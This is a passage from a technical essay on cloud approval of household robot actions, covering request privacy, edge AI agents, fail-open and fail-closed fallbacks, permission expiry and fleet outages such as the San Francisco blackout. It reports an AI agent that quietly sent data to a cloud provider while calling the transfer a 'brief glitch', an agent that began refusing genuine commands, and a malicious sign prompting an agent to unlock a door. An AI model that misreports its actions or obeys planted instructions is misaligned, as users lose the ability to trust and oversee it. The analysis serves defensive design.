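Of the three methods, this one needs the least change to work with approval, because it concerns when and where to ask, not what the server returns. A robot taking medicine to a bedroom with poor Wi-Fi can send its request from the hall and receive the verdict before it goes in. A household robot could build its own signal map by recording connection strength as it cleans. The company should set the reserved time using a high percentile of past response times, because an average plus a modest margin would leave too many verdicts late.

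Asking earlier means the robot acts on an older verdict. A 20-second expiry, as in the front-door example, might run out before the robot reached the bed. A prescription rarely changes within a few minutes, so the company could allow a longer expiry for medicine. Just before handing over the dose, the robot would still have to confirm that it has the right tablets and the right person.

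## Limiting what the requests reveal

A robot that requests approval 200 times a day also sends the company 200 descriptions of what is happening in the home. The company can restrict who reads these descriptions and shorten them, but a server that receives less information about a behaviour will sometimes wrongly approve or reject it.

### What the company learns

A stream of requests can disclose:

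- pictures of rooms and people, including details that don't affect the verdict
- maps, which show the size and layout of the home
- the behaviours themselves, since a request to hand over a heart tablet reveals an illness even without a picture
- the household's identity, which the server needs to find the right records
- routines, which anyone with a few weeks of timestamps can work out.

Encrypting the connection doesn't hide any of this from the company, because its server has to read the request. *SoK* (2026), a review of security and privacy in robots that run on large AI models, describes this problem for robots that send camera views to an outside service for object detection. The service may receive far more of the scene than it needs.

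Robot vacuum manufacturers can accumulate a lot of data about a home on their servers. In *So fresh, so clean*, Onik, Alsmadi and colleagues (2024) intercepted the traffic between a Roomba's phone app and its cloud service and found six undocumented interfaces. Using the account's login details, they retrieved the owner's name and email address, maps of the rooms and a full history of cleaning jobs, including how long each job took and whether the owner had started it from the app or by hand. In a staged crime scene, the body and knives appeared in the data as hazards or obstacles.

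Onik and colleagues used a valid login, so they showed what a police officer or a thief with the same login could learn, not that an outsider could break in. *From bits to atoms* cites the study as evidence that leaked data can become a physical risk, because the data may reveal a home's layout, its occupants' routines and ways to get in.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

Encryption hides a message's contents from outsiders, but not its size or timing. Ulsmåg, Lin and Lee (2024), in *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments*, tested how much an eavesdropper could infer from a Roomba i7's traffic. In a home in Oslo, they triggered six kinds of event ten times each and looked for packet sizes that appeared every time. Scheduled cleaning, for example, had a signature of six sizes. They then moved the robot to a home in Drammen and repeated the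 events.

| Event | Recognised in the second home | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled cleaning | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Using the app | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Removing the dust bin | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Cleaning started automatically by another device or service | 6 of 10 | 10 |
| Cleaning started from the app | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Cleaning started with the button | 0 of 10 | 0 |

The table gives the best signature for each event. Scheduled cleaning often means that nobody is home, and removing the bin means that somebody is. The signatures didn't always work in the second home because some packet sizes changed. All ten button-started cleanings in Oslo included a 903-byte packet, but those in Drammen had packets of 745 or 809 bytes instead. The test covered one robot in two homes. The team counted false alarms only among the 60 events it had triggered, so weeks of ordinary use could produce more.

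An eavesdropper may not need access to the home's internet connection. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (Burgiel, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, used encrypted wireless traffic to infer when people were sleeping, working or watching media, and to estimate the layout of a neighbour's flat. *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic* (2023) applied similar methods to a robot arm, using 200 recordings of four actions, including pouring water and turning on a switch. *SoK* concludes from research of this kind that encrypted traffic can reveal a robot's movements and the order of its work.

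An approval system could hide the size of its requests by padding them all to the same length. Hiding their timing would require extra messages and delay real requests. Suppose each robot in the hypothetical fleet sent a 1-kilobyte message every five seconds, whether or not it had a question. It would send 17,280 messages a day, or about 17 megabytes, and a real request would wait an average of 2.5 seconds to be sent. The server would receive 2,000 messages a second instead of 23, although it could discard the empty ones without evaluating them. Its replies would also have to follow a fixed pattern.

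### A home run by AI agents

Another option is to keep the messages inside the home. In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement in a home-automation system they used every day. Three AI agents, running on a small desktop computer, an Android phone and a mini PC, controlled lights, switches and other devices. The agents exchanged messages over a private network using MQTT, a common smart-home protocol.

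During a ten-minute session of 280 operations (50 messages, 200 sensor readings and 30 light commands), the mini PC sent nothing to outside addresses. Ten operations through OpenAI's cloud service sent 64,981 bytes to three outside addresses. Zhan and colleagues describe this as 65 kilobytes of context per planning cycle, but the total covers ten operations, so the average is about 6.5 kilobytes each. When they compared operations of the same type, the cloud call sent 3,244 bytes and the local one 805.

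The agents called Claude, Gemini and GPT models over the internet, but the local measurement, which found no outside traffic, left out these calls. The cloud measurement consisted only of such calls, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the two workloads don't match. Their result shows that sensor readings and light commands can stay in the home, but not that the agents' reasoning about them stayed there.

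Data can also leave a device unexpectedly. The team sent the phone's agent 109 kilobytes of sensor data, more than its model could handle. The agent software passed the job to Anthropic's cloud service without telling the user, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch". The team discovered the transfer by monitoring the phone's network traffic, which included ten lookups of Anthropic's address. The paper calls the phone's original model local in this test, although its set-up description lists Gemini 3.1 Pro and says model calls went to cloud providers. Either way, data went to a company that the user hadn't expected to receive it. A household robot could prevent this by blocking any outside address not on an approved list.

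The study also measured how soon a monitor could see what an agent had done. Over 150 trials, an average of 117 milliseconds passed between an agent's command and confirmation that the device had changed state, and 95% of trials took less than 152 milliseconds. The command took 36 milliseconds to reach the message hub, and reading the device's state, changing it and confirming the change took the rest of the time.

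Zhan and colleagues argue that this is fast enough to stop a bad command to a door lock, which takes about 500 milliseconds to move. But the monitor would have only 383 milliseconds to judge the command and stop the bolt. If it sent a photograph with its request to the invented company's server, the verdict would take 419 milliseconds and arrive after the door had unlocked. Without the photograph, it would take 317 milliseconds, leaving 66 to stop the bolt. The robot should therefore get the server's approval before it sends the command.

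When Zhan and colleagues switched off the phone's Wi-Fi, the phone took 35.7 seconds to reconnect through a USB link. Until then, nobody could monitor it or send it commands, and its log entries couldn't reach the rest of the system. Restoring the network connection caused nearly all of the delay, since reconnecting to the message hub took only about 9 milliseconds in separate tests. The USB link is mainly a tool for developers, and the team expects a switch to mobile data to be faster.

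Keeping messages local didn't make them trustworthy. The hub accepted commands with no sender or a false one, copies of earlier messages, and a command sent straight to a safety-critical channel. After these tests, the main agent began treating commands as suspect and refused even genuine ones until a person confirmed them through the messaging app Telegram. Signed messages with single-use numbers, like those between the robot and the approval server, would let the hub reject forged and copied messages.

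### Architecture and model safeguards

Zhan and colleagues conclude that a system's architecture affects its security more than any safeguard in the model or its instructions. The argument is convincing for data exposure, because a household's data has already left the home before any safeguard in a cloud model can act on it.

The experiments don't support the broader claim, because the study did not compare systems with and without model safeguards. It also excluded prompt injection and other attacks on the model, which are the main threats those safeguards address. An agent that runs entirely in the home and sends no data outside could still follow instructions on a malicious sign and unlock the front door.

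A fair test would run the same tasks locally and in the cloud, each with and without safeguards, and count the harmful actions and the data that leaves the device. Where the tasks run would probably explain most of the difference in data, while safeguards could matter more for harmful actions. A company needs both a suitable architecture and safeguards, and Zhan and colleagues say they aren't arguing against model safeguards.

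### What a shorter request leaves out

A hypothetical household robot that makes 200 requests a day would send 13 megabytes if each request included a photograph and took 65 kilobytes. With structured requests of 300 bytes, it would send 60 kilobytes, about 217 times less. Size is only a rough guide to privacy, though, because a few bytes naming a medicine can reveal a serious illness, which is far more than a photograph of an empty carpet reveals.

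The shorter request also leaves out facts that could change the verdict:

| Behaviour | What the short request states | What a photograph might add | How the verdict could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying hot water | Two litres, walking speed, one adult nearby | A toddler partly hidden behind the adult | Allow becomes refuse |
| Handing over medicine | Tablet code, dose, time | The resident looks too drowsy to swallow | Allow becomes pass to a person |
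| Opening the front door | Valid booking code, one visitor | The visitor's uniform doesn't match the booking | Allow becomes pass to a person |

In each case, the robot has missed something, so its short request leaves it out and the server can't correct the mistake. Short requests therefore suit decisions that depend mainly on the company's rules and records, while decisions that depend on how the scene looks may need a picture.

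Leaving out the picture can also make a verdict more reliable. If the server's judge receives only coded fields, a visitor can't influence it directly by holding up a sign with instructions.

The rule for borderline cases shows how much accuracy is worth giving up. In the visitor example, where each mistake did 100 units of harm, suppose the short request reduces the harm of exposure from 0.5 units to 0.05. This 0.45-unit reduction equals the harm from misjudging another 0.45% of visitors. The short request is better as long as the server's error rate, originally 0.5%, stays below 0.95% and everything else stays the same.

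The company could also have the robot send the short request first and add a photograph only if the server requests one. If the server did so in 5% of cases, each robot would send about 710 kilobytes a day. Those cases would take about 735 milliseconds because they need two round trips to the server. This works when the server can detect that information is missing, such as the size of the pot. But nothing in the short request would indicate that there might be a hidden toddler, so the robot should send a photograph with every request involving hot water.

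### Five protections for the remaining data

Each protection below hides something, but the household still has to trust somebody.

| Protection | What it hides | Whom the household still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering on the device | Details the server doesn't need | Whoever writes and updates the filter |
| Partial-hash lookup | The exact item the robot is asking about | The list's keeper, for a complete list and for not piecing lookups together |
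| Relay | The home's network address from the server, and the request's contents from the relay | The two operators, not to combine their records |
| Attested confidential computing | The request's contents from the people who run the server | The chip maker and whoever inspects the program |
| Short retention | Old requests from anyone who gets in later | The company, to delete every copy |

The robot filters its data before sending anything. It can crop a picture to the pot and the route to the sink, or blur the faces of people nearby. If every picture contained one face and the filter missed 1% of them, a robot sending 200 pictures a day would still expose two faces a day. Filtering out too much is also dangerous, because blurring might hide that one of the people is a child. The robot could add each person's approximate height without revealing who they are.

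Partial-hash lookup lets a robot check a list without naming the item. To check whether a kettle is among 100,000 recalled products, the robot computes a digest of the kettle's product code and sends only the first 16 bits. The server returns every digest on the list that starts with those bits, usually one or two, and the robot looks for a match. If there are 50 million products in the world, about 760 share each 16-bit beginning, so the server can't identify the product from those bits alone. A guess may still be correct if only one of the 760 is common in homes.

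Web browsers can use this method to check addresses against lists of dangerous sites. It works only for exact matches, so a robot can't use it to judge whether a plan to carry hot water is safe. The server also can't sign a verdict on an item it can't identify. The robot has to apply the result itself, which makes this a local check against an up-to-date list.

The robot can encrypt its request for the approval server and send it through a relay run by another company. That company can tell which home sent the request but can't read it. The server decrypts the request without receiving the home's network address. The internet standard Oblivious HTTP works this way. If the relay added 20 milliseconds in each direction, the 419-millisecond response time would rise to 459.

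A relay is useful for general questions, such as whether a robot may carry a half-full kettle. It does little for requests about medicine, because they have to identify the resident so that the server can find the prescription. Even for general questions, the robot would have to leave out its usual identity and signature. It could instead use a single-use token to prove that it belongs to the fleet, as long as the server can't trace the token to a particular robot.

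Confidential computing runs the judging program in memory that the server's processor protects from the machine's administrators. The processor signs a statement containing a digest of the program, and the robot checks this statement before it sends anything. The robot then encrypts its request so that only the protected program can decrypt it. Microsoft recommends that companies use this kind of check, called attestation, on their devices, but here the device uses it on the company's server.

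The signed statement identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless. The program could still copy each request to an ordinary disk, so someone has to inspect its code and publish the digest of the approved version. Any change to the program changes the digest, so if the safety rules are part of the program, an urgent rule change will stop robots from sending requests until someone approves the new version. The company can avoid this by keeping the rules in a separate signed file. It should also measure how much the protection slows its own judge, since a 10% slowdown would add 20 milliseconds in the example. If the server passes a request to a person, that person still has to see what it contains.

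Short retention limits how much a single breach can expose. If the company keeps requests for 90 days, a thief could copy 18,000 from each home, compared with 200 if it deletes them after a day. Someone who gains central access can affect a whole fleet, as in the February 2026 breach of about 7,000 DJI Romo vacuums that Zhan and colleagues cite. Deletion has to include backups and logs, and it may not be enough if the company has trained a model on the requests. *From bits to atoms* warns that models can leak information about their training data.

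The company may need evidence after an accident, even if it has deleted the request. The robot could keep an encrypted copy while the server keeps only the verdict, the rule version and a digest of the request. An investigator could use the digest to confirm that nobody had changed the robot's copy. But someone could work out a short request from its digest by trying likely medicines and times. To prevent this, the robot should add a long random value to the request before the server computes the digest, and the server should then delete its copy of that value.

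### Letting the device control disclosure

*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person's own device decide what to send to the cloud. The agents it describes support a person over months or years. If an older person misses a dose of medicine, for example, the agent tries to work out whether they forgot, felt confused or chose not to take it. This requires a detailed history of their health and habits, which the design keeps mainly on their own devices.

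A gateway on the device routes each task according to its sensitivity, its urgency, and whether it needs outside knowledge or more computing power. Sensitive work stays local where possible. When a task needs the cloud, the gateway sends a summary with only the details the task requires and records what it sent. The device checks the answer before acting on it or adding it to the person's history.

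Ding and colleagues identify several weaknesses in this approach. The gateway may misjudge how sensitive a task is, and a summary without a name can still reveal someone's identity, health or routines. The device and the cloud may hold different versions of the same facts, and an update to the cloud model may change how it interprets a summary. The personal history on the device is at risk if the device is lost, shared or hacked. Their proposal is a research agenda, and they suggest testing how much personal information a device can remove before the results get worse.

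Server approval adds a difficulty because the device would choose the evidence used to judge its own plan. The company should therefore set the minimum facts the server needs for each behaviour, and the enforcement point, not the model, should supply them. Ding and colleagues also give the device the final say over the cloud's answers, whereas under server approval the device cannot override a refusal.

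The household can still control what it shares if the company explains the consequences in advance. For example, a resident could block all pictures from the bedroom, knowing that the robot then couldn't get approval to lift anyone there.

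## What the device does when no answer comes

A household robot can lose contact with its server because the Wi-Fi drops, the server breaks down or someone jams the signal. The robot still has to do something, even if that is only to stand still, so the company should choose a fallback for each behaviour in advance. There are four main options.

| Fallback | What the device does | When it suits | Main danger |
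|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | Goes ahead without a verdict | Waiting would do more harm than a mistake | Anyone who can block the answer can switch off the check |
| Fail closed | Refuses the behaviour | The device is in a state where it can safely stay | Harm from not acting |
| Defer | Puts the behaviour off and asks again later | The work isn't urgent | The situation may have changed by then |
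| Switch to a local set | Does only what its local check can judge alone | A long outage, or a behaviour already under way | The local check may miss something |

### When refusing is dangerous

If a robot froze halfway through lifting a resident, she would be stuck above the floor until the connection returned or the battery ran out. The robot must therefore be able to lower her without the server's approval.

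A car has the same problem in a traffic lane. Suppose a driverless car loses contact and stops just past a bend on a road where traffic moves at 100 km/h. A driver who sees it from 80 metres away, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared will hit it at about 55 km/h. The car must be able to leave the lane without anyone's approval.

Owners of Eight Sleep's internet-connected beds had a milder form of this problem on 20 October 2025, when Amazon's cloud service failed. Some beds stuck in an upright position and others overheated, according to The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leaves Eight Sleep smart beds stuck and overheating* (2025). Press reports in the AI Incident Database add that the beds had no offline mode. The company apologised and began shipping an "outage mode" the next day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after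 AWS crash leaves sleepers* (2025). The beds relied on the cloud for control, not for approval, but their owners, like a resident held by a frozen robot, were depending on a device that could not work properly without its server.

The company can avoid many of these situations by letting the robot start a behaviour only if local control could safely finish or abandon it at any point. For example, the robot may lift the resident if it can lower her from any height, and carry a pot if it can always reach somewhere to put it down.

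### Why failing open is weak protection

Web browsers have for years had to either proceed or stop when a server doesn't answer. A website proves its identity with a digital certificate, which the issuer can revoke, for example after someone steals the site's private key. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a browser checks with the issuer's server whether a certificate has been revoked. Let's Encrypt (2022), a certificate issuer, warned that if the server doesn't answer, people could be unable to reach a website or could visit one with a revoked certificate, depending on the browser.

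When a browser fails open, an attacker who controls the network can make it accept a revoked certificate by blocking the revocation check. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* calls such a check pointless and says Google Chrome dropped OCSP in 2012 for this reason. In *Deja vu macOS hits OCSP hurdles*, Helme reported that his devices kept working without problems when he blocked all OCSP checks on his own network.

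For a robot, the choice between failing open and failing closed depends on two kinds of harm. Failing open does less harm on average when:

p × harm of wrongly going ahead < (1 − p) × harm of needlessly refusing

Suppose that p, the chance that the server would have refused the visitor, is 1%, that letting in such a visitor does 100 units of harm, and that leaving a genuine visitor outside does 2. Failing open then does an average of 1 unit of harm per unanswered request and failing closed does 1.98, so the robot should apparently open the door.

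But p must be the figure for unanswered requests, which may differ from the figure for all requests. If one unanswered request in ten comes from a burglar jamming the Wi-Fi, and the server would have refused every burglar, p rises to 10.9%. The expected harm is then 10.9 units if the door fails open and about 1.8 if it fails closed. The company should therefore make the door fail closed unless it can rule out deliberate interference.

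### Apple's slow server and the need for a timeout

macOS uses OCSP to ask Apple's server whether Apple has revoked the certificate of an app's developer. If a Mac can't reach the server, the check fails open, meaning the app is allowed to run anyway. CryptoHack's *macOS OCSP disaster* explains that Apple had little choice about this, because otherwise apps wouldn't work offline. On 12 November 2020, the server could be reached but was slow, and many Macs struggled to open apps.

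Mac apps began hanging on launch the day Apple released macOS Big Sur. *Does Apple really log every app you run?* (2020), by Jacopo Jannone, explains that the server was reachable but extremely slow, so Macs kept waiting instead of skipping the check. *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020), a collection of accounts from the time, includes Mac developer Jeff Johnson's finding that apps opened again if he blocked the connection to the server or disconnected from the internet. Pixel Envy's *Server Issues During Big Sur's Launch Goobered Up Other MacOS Versions* describes an app whose icon bounced for half a minute before it opened.

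When a device has no connection, its software usually gets an error at once and can start the fallback. A slow server sends no error, so the device needs a timeout, which limits how long it waits. Macs either had no timeout for this case or one that was far too long.

A robot's timeout should cover the whole exchange, because separate limits can add up to a long wait. If the software allows 10 seconds each for finding the server's address, connecting and receiving an answer, and tries three times, it could wait 90 seconds, twice the 45 seconds available in the front-door example.

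After the server misses several deadlines in a row, the robot should go straight to its fallback and test the server in the background. Suppose tidying a kitchen takes 30 approvals, each with a five-second timeout. If the server is down, waiting for every approval would waste 150 seconds, compared with 15 if the robot stops waiting after three misses.

Apple blamed a server setting that had stopped Macs from storing the server's answers, along with an unrelated fault in its content delivery network, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Responds to macOS Privacy Concerns*. It changed its servers so that Macs could store answers for longer. Johnson found that the storage time appeared to have risen from five minutes to half a day. Apple's explanation did not mention the timeout.

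Apple also promised that within a year it would add an encrypted protocol for the checks, strong protections against server failure, and a setting to opt out. By March 2022, it was sending new checks to a different address over port 443, which normally carries encrypted traffic, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple should help Ukraine by fulfilling its promises* (2022). But *Apple Memory Holes OCSP Preference* (2023) reports that the promises had disappeared from Apple's support page by late September 2023. The current version of the page, *Safely open apps on your Mac*, says the online checks continue and doesn't mention an opt-out.

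A different Apple check failed closed on 10 March 2026. iPhones would not open apps that developers were testing, because the server that verifies those apps was returning errors. The outage lasted about three hours, according to AppleInsider's *A now resolved Apple server outage stopped developers from verifying apps* (2026). The phones displayed a message asking for an internet connection, although they had one. Before starting the Apple Developer Forums thread *ppq.apple.com returning 502 Bad Gateway* (2026), one developer had created a new certificate, reinstalled the app, restarted the phone and tried both Wi-Fi and mobile data. A robot should tell its owner when the server is at fault, so that the owner doesn't try to fix a working connection.

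### How long an advance approval should last

A Mac that has stored an earlier answer from the server can open an app while the server is down. A robot with advance approval can likewise act during an outage, but approving actions in advance means that withdrawing a permission takes longer.

Suppose an approval lasts 60 minutes and the robot renews it every 30. If contact fails just before a renewal, the approval has 30 minutes left, and if it fails just after, it has 60. The robot can therefore keep working through any outage shorter than 30 minutes, provided it keeps trying after a failed renewal. If it waited another 30 minutes before trying again, the approval would expire just as it made the attempt.

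Now suppose the company withdraws the permission just after a renewal. A connected robot finds out at its next renewal, within 30 minutes. A disconnected robot can't find out, so the old permission can stay in force for the full 60. In general:

longest outage that every robot survives = life − renewal interval

longest use of a withdrawn permission = life

Combining the two gives:

longest use of a withdrawn permission = longest outage survived + renewal interval

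With a fixed renewal interval, each extra minute of protection against outages also lets a withdrawn permission last a minute longer. Renewing more often improves this trade-off but adds work for the server. The table shows the effect for the 10,000 robots, with all times in minutes.

| Life | Renewal interval | Longest outage every robot survives | Longest use of a withdrawn permission, connected | Longest use, disconnected | Renewals per second |
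|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 5.6 |
| 35 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 35 | 33 |
| 60 | 5 | 55 | 5 | 60 | 33 |
| 480 | 30 | 450 | 30 | 480 | 5.6 |

Robots can work through the same outages under either of the first two settings, but the second cuts the longest a robot can keep using a withdrawn permission from 60 minutes to 35. The server must then handle 33 renewals a second, more than the 23 ordinary requests a second it already receives. A company that wants faster withdrawals without this load can send withdrawal notices to connected robots immediately.

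An outage that outlasts the guaranteed period doesn't stop every robot at once. If renewals are spread evenly over time, the share of robots whose approval runs out is:

(outage length − longest outage every robot survives) ÷ renewal interval

With the 60-minute approval, a third of the robots would lose permission before a 40-minute outage ended. All of these settings easily cover the 35.7 seconds that the phone in Zhan and colleagues' study took to change networks.

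The company should base how long a permission lasts on how long it could tolerate a device using one that has been withdrawn, because an attacker can block the connection just after a renewal and keep the old permission in use until it expires. A day may be acceptable for vacuuming, but not for carrying kettles after people have been scalded. Helme found that an OCSP answer from Let's Encrypt stayed valid for seven days. Other servers can store and deliver that answer without a new signature each time, but a browser that relies on it could accept a revoked certificate for a week.

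Issuing approvals that nobody uses can also waste effort. *A scalable OCSP Responder on Cloudflare Workers* describes an issuer with about 300 million certificates. Refreshing the answer for every certificate every 8 or 12 hours would take hundreds of millions of signatures a day, and browsers would probably never request 99% of those answers. The robot company can avoid this by signing an approval only when a robot requests it.

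A robot should warn its owner before an approval runs out. For apps that organisations make for their own staff, an iPhone has to verify the developer's certificate periodically, and if it can't, it may show a message that verification will expire soon, according to Apple's *Install custom enterprise apps on iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*. A robot that missed a renewal could likewise tell the resident that at three o'clock it will stop carrying hot drinks.

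Stored approvals also have to survive a restart. In a list of requirements for web servers that store OCSP answers, sleevi recommends keeping them on disk and checking that the browser will accept each new answer. A robot should likewise keep its old approval until it has verified the new one, but delete the old one at once if the server sends a valid refusal. It also needs a clock that keeps running while the power is off. If the robot can't tell how long it was off, it should treat every stored approval as expired.

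### A controller that never waits for the server

In the tested configuration of *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, each cycle of the controller works as follows:

1. The robot generates 16 possible action sequences covering the next two seconds. They can come from its AI model, a motion planner or a library of skills.
2. A prediction model on a nearby server estimates how much progress each sequence would make and how likely it is to end in a collision, a stuck robot or another failure. The server uses these estimates to rank the sequences.
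3. The robot uses the latest ranking available. If that ranking is more than 300 milliseconds old, or the connection has failed, the robot ignores it and works from its own proposals.
4. A safety filter on the robot tests the sequences against eight fixed rules, which cover collisions, joint limits and forbidden areas, among other things. One rule requires that the robot could still brake safely after the part it is about to perform.
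5. The robot performs the start of the best sequence that passes, then begins again.

If no sequence passes, the robot tries a series of fallbacks. It stops, backs up to the last position from which it had an acceptable action, generates more sequences over a shorter period, and finally asks a person to take over remotely. A lost connection doesn't trigger these fallbacks, because the robot can still propose and filter actions itself. But if it runs out of acceptable actions during an outage, it may be unable to reach the person.

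The team tested parts of this design in a simulator, with 600 runs for each configuration. With both the ranking and the filter, the robot completed 62% of its tasks and collided in 3% of runs. With only the filter, as when the ranking is missing, it completed 55% and collided in 4%. The difference in completed tasks is unlikely to be chance, but the difference in collisions is too small to rule out chance. The robot also got stuck more often without the ranking, in 17% of runs compared with 9%, so losing the server mainly made it less useful.

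The team also timed the system on real computers. Decisions that used the server took a median of 165 milliseconds over a fast local network, and 0.4% exceeded the 300-millisecond limit. However, the paper gives a 99th percentile of 310 milliseconds, which would put at least 1% over the limit. Both figures can be right only if the team measured them differently. The filter took 14 milliseconds. Without the server, the robot's own computer needed a median of 590 milliseconds per decision, too slow to supply a ranking within the limit.

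The team tested the robot in a simulator with and without the ranking, but didn't cut the connection during a run, so switching from one to the other during a task remains an untested proposal. The team also didn't try the system on a physical robot.

The robot can ignore a missing ranking without breaking any rule because the server only advises it, whereas acting without a verdict under server approval would mean failing open. The design is therefore a better model for the local set of behaviours than for compulsory requests. Even for local behaviours, the safety filter needs an accurate description of what the robot is carrying. The paper's guarantee doesn't cover loads missing from the filter's model, so designers would have to include the weight and movement of a resident in the robot's arms.

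### Choosing a fallback for each behaviour

The company can choose fallbacks in five steps:

1. Divide the behaviour into stages, such as before, during and after a lift.
2. For each stage, check whether the device can safely stay as it is.
3. If it can't, define a way out that needs no verdict, such as lowering the resident or leaving the traffic lane.
4. If it can, compare the harm of going ahead with the harm of refusing, allowing for people who block the connection on purpose. Defer the behaviour if waiting does little harm, and set a time when the deferral ends.
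5. If the behaviour requires someone's consent or professional judgement, don't let it fail open. Find another way to reach a person, such as a mobile connection that doesn't depend on the home's Wi-Fi.

For the five household behaviours, the choices might be:

| Behaviour | No verdict before it starts | Contact lost partway through |
|---|---|---|
| Catching a falling cup | Decide locally as usual | No change |
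| Vacuuming | Defer it | Continue until the advance approval expires, then return to the charger |
| Opening the front door to a visitor | Keep it locked and call the resident, who can open it by hand | Close and lock the door once the doorway is clear |
| Handing over medicine | Ask again, then call a carer before the dose is overdue | Finish the approved handover if the local check still passes |
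| Lifting a person | Don't start, and call a carer | Finish the lift or lower the person under local control |

A robot that gives medicine needs a limit on how long it can delay a dose while waiting for the server, because a one-hour delay can be harmless and a six-hour delay dangerous. The prescription should set that limit, and the robot needs to store it before the connection fails.

### Returning to normal

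A verdict that arrives after the outage may describe a room that no longer exists. Suppose the robot asks to carry a pot of hot water, hears nothing and leaves the pot on the hob. The server's approval arrives two minutes later, when a child is playing on the kitchen floor. The robot can avoid acting on it by following this procedure:

1. Cancel each request when its deadline passes. The enforcement point removes the request number from its list, so a late approval no longer matches anything. It can keep the number on a separate list for late refusals, which may stop a behaviour that went ahead without a verdict, as long as stopping is safe.
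2. Wait for a steady connection, for example until the server has answered test messages on time for a full minute. Otherwise a weak signal could switch the robot in and out of its fallback every few seconds. A random extra delay keeps the whole fleet from returning at once.
3. Download the current rules and any withdrawn permissions before renewing the stored approvals.
4. Go through the deferred behaviours and drop those that nobody needs any more. A visitor who left an hour ago doesn't need the door opened. For the rest, send new requests.
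5. Send the server a log of what the robot did during the outage, including anything it did without a verdict.

If the connection returns while the robot is lowering a resident, the robot should finish lowering them under local control before it starts this procedure.

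## Keeping one fault or overload from stopping the fleet

A fallback that works for one robot can fail when all 10,000 need it on the same evening. For example, a carer who can take a few calls an hour can't take thousands. The company therefore has to consider how many robots lose contact with the server at the same time, as well as how often each one does.

### Scattered and simultaneous failures

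Suppose each home's connection in the invented fleet works 99.5% of the time and the server works 99.95% of the time. If they fail independently, the share of requests that go unanswered is:

1 − (0.995 × 0.9995) = 0.55%

About 11,000 of the 2 million daily requests fail. Home connections cause about 10,000 of these failures and the server about 1,000, so better Wi-Fi looks like the more useful investment.

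But a server failure affects every robot at once, whereas connection failures are scattered across the fleet. On average, 50 robots are offline at any moment because of their own connections, and if those connections fail independently, the number will rarely exceed 75. The server's 0.05% downtime adds up to 4.4 hours a year. If all 4.4 hours came in one failure, about 365,000 requests would go unanswered, and a support team that can cope with 50 stranded robots would have to deal with 10,000.

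Home connections can also fail together. If 2,000 of the homes use the same internet provider, one fault there disconnects 2,000 robots. The Next Web (2026) calls this correlated failure. Centrally managed robotaxi fleets have introduced the risk to cars, but trains already had it, since a signalling fault can stop every train on a line. The Next Web therefore goes too far in arguing that the risk has no equivalent in conventional transport.

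The server's availability figure also has to include every service a verdict depends on. Suppose the server needs five services in turn: a network entry point, the judging model, the store of rules, the household's records and the signing service. If each works 99.95% of the time and they fail independently, all five are working at once only 99.75% of the time. That means 22 hours of outages a year, compared with 4.4 for a single service.

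### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services, that the vehicles then wait for the answer. These requests are closer to strict server approval than most of Waymo's remote assistance, in which the vehicle can carry on without an answer.

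The times below come from Waymo's filing and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency prepared with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights failed, and Waymo's vehicles coped |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reached the substation and had to move a Waymo vehicle that was blocking traffic |
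| About 3 p.m. | Waymo began returning cars to the depot because some of its own facilities had lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rose well above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance set out, met a disabled Waymo vehicle and arrived 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers called Waymo about a vehicle blocking firefighters on their way to another fire; ten minutes later, one was still on hold |
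| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended its ride service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city received its largest number of reports about driverless vehicles |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the vehicle couldn't proceed without outside help. The vehicle drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

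After a city hearing in March 2026, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it appears to have counted each stop as a separate vehicle. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with Waymo's filing, from which SFMTA calculated a maximum of 64.

Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company did not report in either of its accounts how many of those crossings needed a confirmation or how many agents were on duty, so the size of the overload is unknown. The figure of about 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles dates from February 2026, two months later. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of agents to vehicles or how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic.

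The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA considers this an undercount because staff were too busy to record everything. In seven of the incidents, vehicles blocked public transport, once delaying it for 41 minutes. A second queue formed at Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

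Waymo told the CPUC in January that stalled vehicles had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The fire department's records list three, including one that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency department, told the March hearing that responders were "becoming a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", according to Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026).

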